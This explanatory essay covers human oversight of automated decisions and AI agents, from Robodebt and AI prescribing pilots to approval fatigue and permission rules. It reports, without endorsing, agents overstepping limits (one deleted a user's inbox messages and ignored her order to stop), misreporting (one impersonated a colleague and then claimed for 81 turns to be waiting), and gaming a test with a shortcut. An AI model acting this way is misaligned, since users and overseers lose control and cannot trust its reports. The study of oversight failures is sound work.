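Another option is to keep both people and add the software as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study by Dembrower and colleagues in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to the consensus conference even when neither radiologist had selected it. This protects the radiologists from being swayed by the software, but they still have to do every first reading. More evidence is coming from a £10 million programme that will involve nearly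 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

The benefits office could copy the Swedish design. Reviewers would have 43 seconds per reading if every file were read twice, but 79 seconds if only the 100 most doubtful files got a second reading. The Swedish researchers had good reason to trust their software's ranking, since earlier studies had found 87–90% of screen-detected cancers among scans that scored 10. The office would need similar evidence for its own ranking. Even then, both readers will probably miss the same doubled wage if the first screen leaves out the payslips.

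### Appeals, and what happened with Robodebt

The person affected by a decision can start an appeal. An officer or tribunal that didn't make the decision then reviews the file and that person's account, often months later, and can reverse the result. Many people have a legal right to appeal but don't always use it. Suppose that 25 of the benefits office's 40 daily errors are wrongful refusals, and that one in five of those applicants appeals and wins. Appeals then correct five errors, leaving 20 people wrongly refused and 15 wrongly paid.

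People can win appeals without changing how an agency makes its next decision. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in mid-2015, is an extreme case. To recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010, the government compared the incomes people had reported with tax records. It planned to apply the process to some 866,857 possible cases, according to passages of the official inquiry's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia.

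The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". Someone might earn A$26,000 in six months of work, then live on benefits for six months with no earnings. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so the person seems to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. They then get a demand to repay money they were entitled to.

People appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviews government decisions. The minister Bill Shorten says in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in a series of decisions from 2016. The Canberra Times reports that the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, did not appeal against 2017 rulings by the tribunal member Terry Carney or against similar ones that followed. An appeal would have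 made the cases public by taking them to the tribunal's second tier. The department, in the inquiry's words, "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and continued averaging.

The rulings didn't reach everyone in the department who needed them. A tribunal found in 2017 that the debts were not legally enforceable, but the senior official in charge of internal reviews admitted that she had never read the ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

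The government continued until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely by averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the inquiry published by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. By then it had wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, as The New Daily (2023) reported, or about A$2,000 each. Shorten put the number of victims at 433,000.

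The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) has a section on the checks that might have stopped the scheme but did not or could not. These included the tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner. The Australian Government has accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, including several that aim to stop officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions.

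The tribunal did its job by judging the cases before it, and it found the legal flaw years before the scheme ended. But nobody had an effective duty to apply a finding about one person's debt to the method that had produced all the others. An agency in this position can therefore lose an appeal, cancel one debt, and keep collecting the rest.

One answer would be to require an agency that loses a case on a point of law either to appeal, so that a higher body settles the question in public, or to stop using the method. The agency could appeal to prevent a single eccentric ruling from halting a whole payment system, which is the usual worry about such a rule. Australia's department chose not to appeal.

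### Audits of overall patterns

An auditor looks at the records of many decisions together, perhaps once a month or once a year, and can recommend or order a change to the rule, the software or the staffing. This is how the benefits office would discover the excess errors in the west of the city. But audits are slow, and the office will have issued 800 wrong decisions by the end of the first 20 working days. Changing the rule doesn't help those applicants unless the office also reopens their cases.

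Totals can hide important changes. If errors fell from 20 to 10 a day in the east while rising from 20 to 30 in the west, the office would still report 40 errors a day. An auditor would notice the change only if they thought to compare districts.

A more basic danger is that reviewers check decisions against the wrong standard. An auditor who asked whether officials had averaged incomes correctly could have approved nearly every Robodebt demand. Comparing groups of people might not have revealed the problem either, because the method was unlawful for everybody. Random samples and second readers can also miss a flaw in the rule itself, so somebody has to check whether the rule is right, which may take a lawyer rather than a statistician.

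The table compares the four forms as the benefits office might use them.

| Form | Who reviews | What they see | When | What they can change | Who remains uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Experienced caseworkers | 50 complete files | After the letters go out | Those decisions | On average 38 of the 40 people, unless a finding leads to a search |
| Second reader | Another reviewer | The same file, sometimes with the first opinion | Before the letter goes out | That decision | Anyone whose error both readers miss |
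| Appeal | A separate officer or a tribunal | One file and the applicant's account | Weeks or months later | That decision | Anyone who doesn't appeal, including people paid by mistake |
| Audit | Analysts or outside auditors | Records of thousands of decisions | Monthly or yearly | The rule, the software or the workload | People harmed earlier, unless the office reopens their cases |

### How a finding passes between layers

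An organisation can combine several of these forms, but only if it shares findings between them. Gaube and colleagues propose at least three layers of oversight and work through an example in which software helps radiologists find bleeding and other problems on head scans.

In the real-time layer, which runs throughout the working day, the radiologist who writes the report compares the software's output with the scan and the patient's history, and can override the output for that patient.

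The systemic layer consists of senior radiologists, safety teams and the system's designers. They meet every week or month, or after an incident, and look for trends such as a cluster of overrides, a jump in alerts, or many IT complaints. They can retrain the software, restrict it to certain patients, change the staff's training, or suspend the software.

Regulators, compliance officers and accreditation bodies form the compliance layer. They look at audit findings, reports of harm and negligence claims, and compare them with legal requirements and with the uses for which the software has approval. They can demand retraining, impose sanctions or withdraw the software's certification. (Gaube and colleagues define this layer as monitoring "in real-time", but the radiology example has periodic audits and investigations after serious incidents.)

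Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the software starts to miss small bleeds on its images. A radiologist spots one and corrects the report, which protects that one patient, then files a note about the discrepancy. At the monthly review, a safety officer sees nine such notes and realises that all nine scans came from the new machine. The hospital's governance committee stops using the software with that scanner and tells the supplier. The supplier or the hospital notifies the regulator, which can order a fix for every other hospital with the same scanner.

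This route can fail at three points. The radiologist may correct the report without filing a note, since the patient is now safe. The safety officer may have no record of which scanner took each image. The committee may assume that the supplier is already dealing with the problem. If each of the three does their part 80% of the time, independently of the others, the hospital stops using the software with that scanner only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

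Gaube and colleagues want organisations to write down who does what in each layer, and they provide a template. They tried it on four examples, and for hiring software it revealed a risk that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other. They haven't measured whether hospitals that use the template miss fewer bleeds, so for now the case for layers rests mainly on failures like Robodebt, where nobody linked the layers.

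### Reviewers who can't see what they changed

People who review decisions afterwards also need findings to go in the other direction. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and each tutor had to read at least five of the anonymised chats a week and comment on how the assistant had behaved. At that minimum, the tutors would have read about 480 chats over 12 weeks. There were 2,493 interactions, so most may never have been reviewed.

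The tutors' comments changed the assistant only once, in the ninth week, when the researchers rewrote its instructions so that it gave shorter explanations and revealed less in its hints. The lecturer had sensibly wanted to be sure that the feedback was good before letting it affect students. Until that week, tutors also had no way within the review tool to contact a student who had received a bad explanation.

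The tutors found the work repetitive and were unsure whether it made any difference. Several said the same amount of reading would be more bearable if they could see it having an effect. The researchers improved the software in the ninth week, and the tutors liked being able to choose which chats to read and to share interesting ones with each other, but they were still unsure whether the reading mattered.

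They also lacked a shared idea of what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed that a behaviour which seemed wrong in one chat seemed right in another. The study argues that better software can show reviewers where they disagree but can't resolve those disagreements, because somebody in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave. The benefits office has the same problem when no document proves hardship. If one caseworker counts a refusal as an error and another doesn't, their combined error count will mean little.

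The study covered eight people on one course and examined their experience of the work, not how many errors they caught. It is still a warning for anyone planning to rely on after-the-fact review. Telling caseworkers each month what their findings changed would take an office very little time and might keep them reading carefully.

### Loosening review in stages

Review can also change form as people learn more about a system. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a visit to a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after they are made. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short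 list of topical treatments.

Patient 101 is therefore the first who can receive a wrong prescription before any doctor has looked at it. From patient 501 onwards, a wrong prescription may never come to a doctor's attention.

Utah had already tried a similar sequence with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and that later reviews cover a random sample of about 10%. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The department describes agreements like the one with Doctronic as 12-month tests that gather data, not endorsements.

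Evidence that the AI is safe has to come from what the physician found, because reaching a certain number of patients isn't evidence by itself. Even 100 patients without a mistake leave some doubt, since an AI that gets 3% of prescriptions wrong has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰). After 500 patients without a mistake, the same reasoning puts the likely upper limit on the error rate at about 0.6%.

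The evidence is even weaker for each treatment on the list. If the first 100 patients were spread evenly over five treatments, each treatment would have 20 prescriptions, and if all 20 were correct, the error rate could still be as high as 14%. It is better to count separately for each class of drug, as in the Doctronic pilot. The first 100 patients may also include no one with a rare condition that makes a treatment unsuitable. If one patient in 200 has such a condition, the chance of seeing at least one is 39% among the first 100 patients and 92% among the first 500.

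Before anyone drops the physician's approval, Utah should check how many prescriptions the physician changed and how serious the mistakes were, and compare the results with a limit set in advance. The Swedish screening trial included a similar check. After 80,000 women had enrolled, the AI group had to show a detection rate of more than three cancers per 1,000 women, and falling short would have been grounds to halt the trial. The group's rate was 6.1 per 1,000.

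Planting a few false prescriptions among the first 100 would also show whether the physician was really checking them. A physician's approval can't reveal a bad skin reaction two weeks later, so somebody should ask the patients how they are before the first step as well as the second.

Moving to a weekly sample requires evidence of how likely the sample is to reveal errors. If the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rises to 5%, the physician has a 64% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week. That may be good enough for acne creams, since most patients can stop the treatment if it irritates their skin, but it would be much too low for a drug that can cause permanent damage.

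Asking for more evidence can leave some of these patients waiting a long time for a doctor or never seeing one. Doctors also make prescribing mistakes, so their error rate is a fairer standard than perfection. But the rules should allow review to tighten as well as loosen. If the weekly sample turns up a serious error, the physician should go back to approving every prescription of that kind until someone finds the cause. If the company replaces its model after the 500th patient, the count should start again, because the physician's earlier reviews were of the old model.

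## Can one person oversee an AI agent that takes many steps?

In the first stage of Utah's pilot, the physician acts at a fixed point, after the AI has written a prescription and before the patient gets it. Someone who gives work to an AI agent has no such point. The agent may search files, write to people, change records and revise its own plan, and the user has to work out which of these steps need attention.

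Suppose the benefits office replaces its software with an agent that handles each application in 25 steps. It fetches payslips, looks up tax records, emails an employer, updates the applicant's record and finally sends a letter. If the four reviewers had to approve every step, they would have 25,000 approvals a day and about three and a half seconds for each. At 30 seconds per step, reviewing one application would take twelve and a half minutes, so a caseworker might as well decide it by hand.

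It is risky for a reviewer to skip most of the steps because a mistake carries over into later ones. If the agent records a wage twice at step 4, every later step can be correct given the wrong total, and a reviewer who checks step 20 will see a calculation that adds up. Long tasks also need very reliable steps. If any mistake spoils the result and mistakes are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will get only 78% of applications right over 25 steps (0.99²⁵). To match the old software's 96%, it would need to get each step right about 99.84% of the time.

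Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the first error in 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before it became visible was two-thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the next 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

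An AI model did the annotation. Every run had failed, so these figures don't show how often agents recover from early errors. They do suggest that a person could have stopped many of the failures by reading the right line in time, but finding that line is hard.

### From the goal to what the agent does

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published in July 2026 by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh report on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. They argue that people who use agents delegate discretion as well as action, because the agent also decides how to do the job. They use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does. The agent can go wrong when it turns the goal into a plan, and again when it carries out the plan.

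One of the laboratory's tasks used videos of fruit flies moving while a small light turned on and off. The agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly, then averages those across the group. The agent produced a tidy file, and its numbers were close enough to the right answer to pass the test.

The team found the problem only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. It had used one fly with a lot of tracking data to represent all the flies, skipping the averages for each fly. By luck, that fly moved at close to the average speed. Suppose three flies move at 8, 10 and 12 millimetres a second. The middle fly alone gives the correct average of 10, but in the next video the fly with the most data might be the one moving at 12, and the answer would be 20% too high. The shortcut also discarded the differences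 between flies that made the comparison scientifically meaningful.

A prompt asking permission for each step would probably not have helped, since reading a file and calculating an average both look harmless.

Passi and Singh list four things an overseer needs: knowledge of what the agent can and can't do, observation of what it is doing, control over how it works, and the ability to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three, because an overseer can't use a pause button well without knowing when to press it. They say agent developers have concentrated on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a readable account of what the agent has done. Their list leaves out whether the overseer is alert and wants to do the job well, which Sterz and colleagues include in their conditions.

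People can try to meet these needs before, during or after a run, and the laboratory ran into trouble each time.

Before a run, users steer the agent by setting limits and explaining the task. The team argued about how much to explain. With a minimal prompt, the agent had to work out most of the method itself. A maximal prompt gave it intermediate steps and ready-made functions, but one researcher worried that this would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt and cost more to run with the maximal one.

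Users can monitor what the agent does during a run. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, could quickly check a task about how flies walk by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right legs. The legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has already gone wrong. But the plot can look fine even when the labels are off by one video frame, which happens if an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one.

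After a run, users can audit the record, which is how the team caught the single fly, but this can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a system of five agents had to find the two US cities farthest apart among those where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. A user would need about half an hour to read them all and check that one answer.

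The fieldwork shows how oversight goes wrong but not how often. The team mostly ran agents on prepared tasks and examined the records later, so the evidence is more direct for auditing than for live monitoring. They also knew the right answer and method in advance, unlike most people who use an agent at work.

### How often do people step in?

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build AI agents. Among the 60 who answered the question and had a system in use or in a pilot, 68% said their agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Developers limited the steps because the tasks were complex, the agents' plans were unpredictable and long runs were slow. The survey is not recent, as it ran from July to October 2025, and its sample is not representative, because it recruited through events, an online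 course and professional networks. It also doesn't show how well people checked the work when the agent stopped.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) In the terms used earlier, people move from being in the loop to being on the loop as they gain experience.

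Anthropic is partly right to take the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruptions also don't show how many mistakes users missed. Among other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, where a mistake may be harder to spot. Anthropic used its own model to do the classifying, and the data didn't include any review that took place elsewhere.

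How much review an agent needs depends on more than its accuracy. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases that required answering a question about a patient's records, such as whether the patient's kidneys were injured after a scan. The agent also stated its confidence, which a hospital could use to decide when to send an answer to a clinician. Without human review, two systems were almost equally accurate, GPT-5.4 at 72.8% and Sonnet 5 at 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%.

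This is probably because Sonnet 5's confidence better indicated which of its answers were wrong. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed a difference of almost 100 reviews per 1,000 cases.

The percentages depend on assumptions about the reviewers. If reviewers corrected every error they saw, checking a random 12% of GPT-5.4's cases would raise its accuracy from 72.8% to 76%. The much higher figure presumably allows for statistical uncertainty and for reviewers who miss errors. An accuracy target of 76% would be far too low for most medical decisions.

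### Approval fatigue

When an agent keeps asking for permission, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate, like a low override rate in an office, doesn't by itself show that people are inattentive, because most of the requests were probably safe.

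Anthropic also ran a version of the planted-error test, which is much better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have stopped only six more.

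These results helped Anthropic justify making the automated check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for that to explain easily. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the check missed 17%.

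Some approval prompts are almost impossible to judge, even for an alert user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

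For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only mean the person is tired. An agent that stops asking about deletions because someone clicked "yes" 40 times may be learning from that person's least reliable approvals.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

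Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that people who supervise agents for a long time lose the attention, critical judgment and practical skill the job requires. The evidence comes from three kinds of technology.

The evidence about agents themselves is thin. Much of it comes from Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, who interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. Some developers took shortcuts, such as treating code as correct because it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues add developers' own accounts of how dull it is to supervise an agent. Neither source measured anybody's skills before and after months of this work. (Samir Passi co-wrote both papers as well as the laboratory study, so the three are not fully independent.)

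For chatbots, Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. The claim that skills fade rests largely on research into older automation, including Bainbridge's work on industrial plants and later studies of the out-of-the-loop problem.

The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is direct evidence about agents, but it happened within single sessions. A break might restore the testers' attention, whereas a faded skill takes longer to rebuild. It is reasonable to expect agents to weaken people's skills as earlier machines did, but nobody seems to have shown this yet.

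Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to produce confident, oversimplified plans. Users would then find it even harder to notice mistakes.

They propose remedies for both developers and employers:

- Developers can ask users to write down their own view before they see the agent's, put questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at important points, and group related actions so that a reviewer sees the whole change at once.
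- Employers can make people do the underlying task regularly without AI, enforce breaks, rotate staff, and give the oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work.
- Either can plant known errors and give overseers a rest or more training when they miss them.

Nobody has tested all of these measures together. Recording their own view first didn't help the physicians in the heart-sound trial. Breaks and planted errors look more promising because they still work when the overseer's judgment is failing. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking overseers this closely is a form of workplace surveillance.

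Some people object that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent takes actions. Another objection is that better agents will need less oversight. They answer that flexible systems will always fail sometimes, which is true, but fewer mistakes can make up for weaker oversight. If an agent makes 40 harmful mistakes in 1,000 tasks and its overseer catches half, 20 get through. If a better agent makes ten and a bored overseer catches one, nine get through. The people affected are safer with the better agent, unless the remaining mistakes are much more serious.

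### What should a person approve?

The benefits office could require a reviewer's approval for fewer of the agent's 25 steps. The table assumes that two of them, the email to the employer and the final letter, can't be undone.

| What reviewers approve | Approvals a day | Time for each | What can get past them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 25,000 | 3.5 seconds | Nearly anything that takes thought |
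| Only the email and the letter | 2,000 | 43 seconds | An early mistake that neither one reveals |
| A plan for each application | 1,000 | 86 seconds | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| Nothing, because rules set beforehand decide | 0 | None | Whatever the rules allow |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent always ask before an irreversible action, such as deleting a file, sending an email or buying something, and generally not ask before a reversible one. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its data were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions would ask about four times, and a person is more likely to read four prompts than 500.

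But a reviewer may not be able to judge an irreversible action by looking at it. The necessary information may lie elsewhere, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. The benefits agent might read an applicant's medical file, copy a sentence into its notes, and then ask to email the notes to the employer. Unless the prompt shows where the sentence came from, the reviewer will approve what looks like an ordinary email.

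Reversible mistakes can also do damage if nobody notices them. The agent that used one fly did nothing irreversible, but a laboratory could have published the result. Undoing a mistake doesn't always help, either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs, because in most of the others it would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

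People seem to pay more attention when approving a plan than when approving single actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of requests for single actions, though many of those rejections may reflect taste rather than danger. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a coding agent, Devin, that asks for approval of the plan and later of the finished code. This pairing is sensible because the second check can catch departures from the plan before the code is used.

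Rules set in advance should spare people from repeated decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven, compared with about 40% for people who first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

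The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. For each category, people could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40% among people who decided on each action individually. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected already. Yan added some participants to the rules group later, without random assignment, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

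The "never" rules did automatically block 31 actions that went too far. They suit an organisation that already knows what it wants to forbid. The benefits office could rule that the agent may never send medical information to an employer, and no tired reviewer could then approve it by mistake. But the software still has to recognise a forbidden action. When Yan tested a program that sorted tools into categories, a "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped.

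### Builders, deployers and users

When OpenAI launched an agent in ChatGPT in 2025, it told users, "you're always in control". Yan describes a safety researcher who told a different agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming and didn't stop when she told it to. She had given the right instruction and noticed the problem, but only the agent's builders could have made the instruction binding. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists this kind of failure in its taxonomy, as well as the failure to return control until after the agent has done something important.

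Passi and Singh therefore want to divide responsibility among builders, deployers and users, so that users don't become moral crumple zones, taking the blame for other people's choices. Users still have to judge the work, but builders should let them click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and should show the few signs that matter instead of a scrolling log. Deployers should secure access to the records before anything goes wrong, give overseers enough time and training, and specify who can halt an agent or take away its access.

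Passi and Singh say the market often rewards agents that finish jobs smoothly over agents whose work is easy to inspect, and a recommendation won't change that incentive. A deployer has more leverage before it signs a contract, because it can still refuse to buy an agent that doesn't keep usable records.

In the benefits office, the supplier could link the income figure in each letter to the payslips behind it, so that a reviewer can spot a doubled wage within 86 seconds. The manager could forbid the most dangerous actions and decide which others need approval. Somebody other than the reviewers could read ten runs a week from start to finish, including runs that ended in the right decision, because reviewers who see only the letters would never find faults that appear only in the agent's earlier steps.
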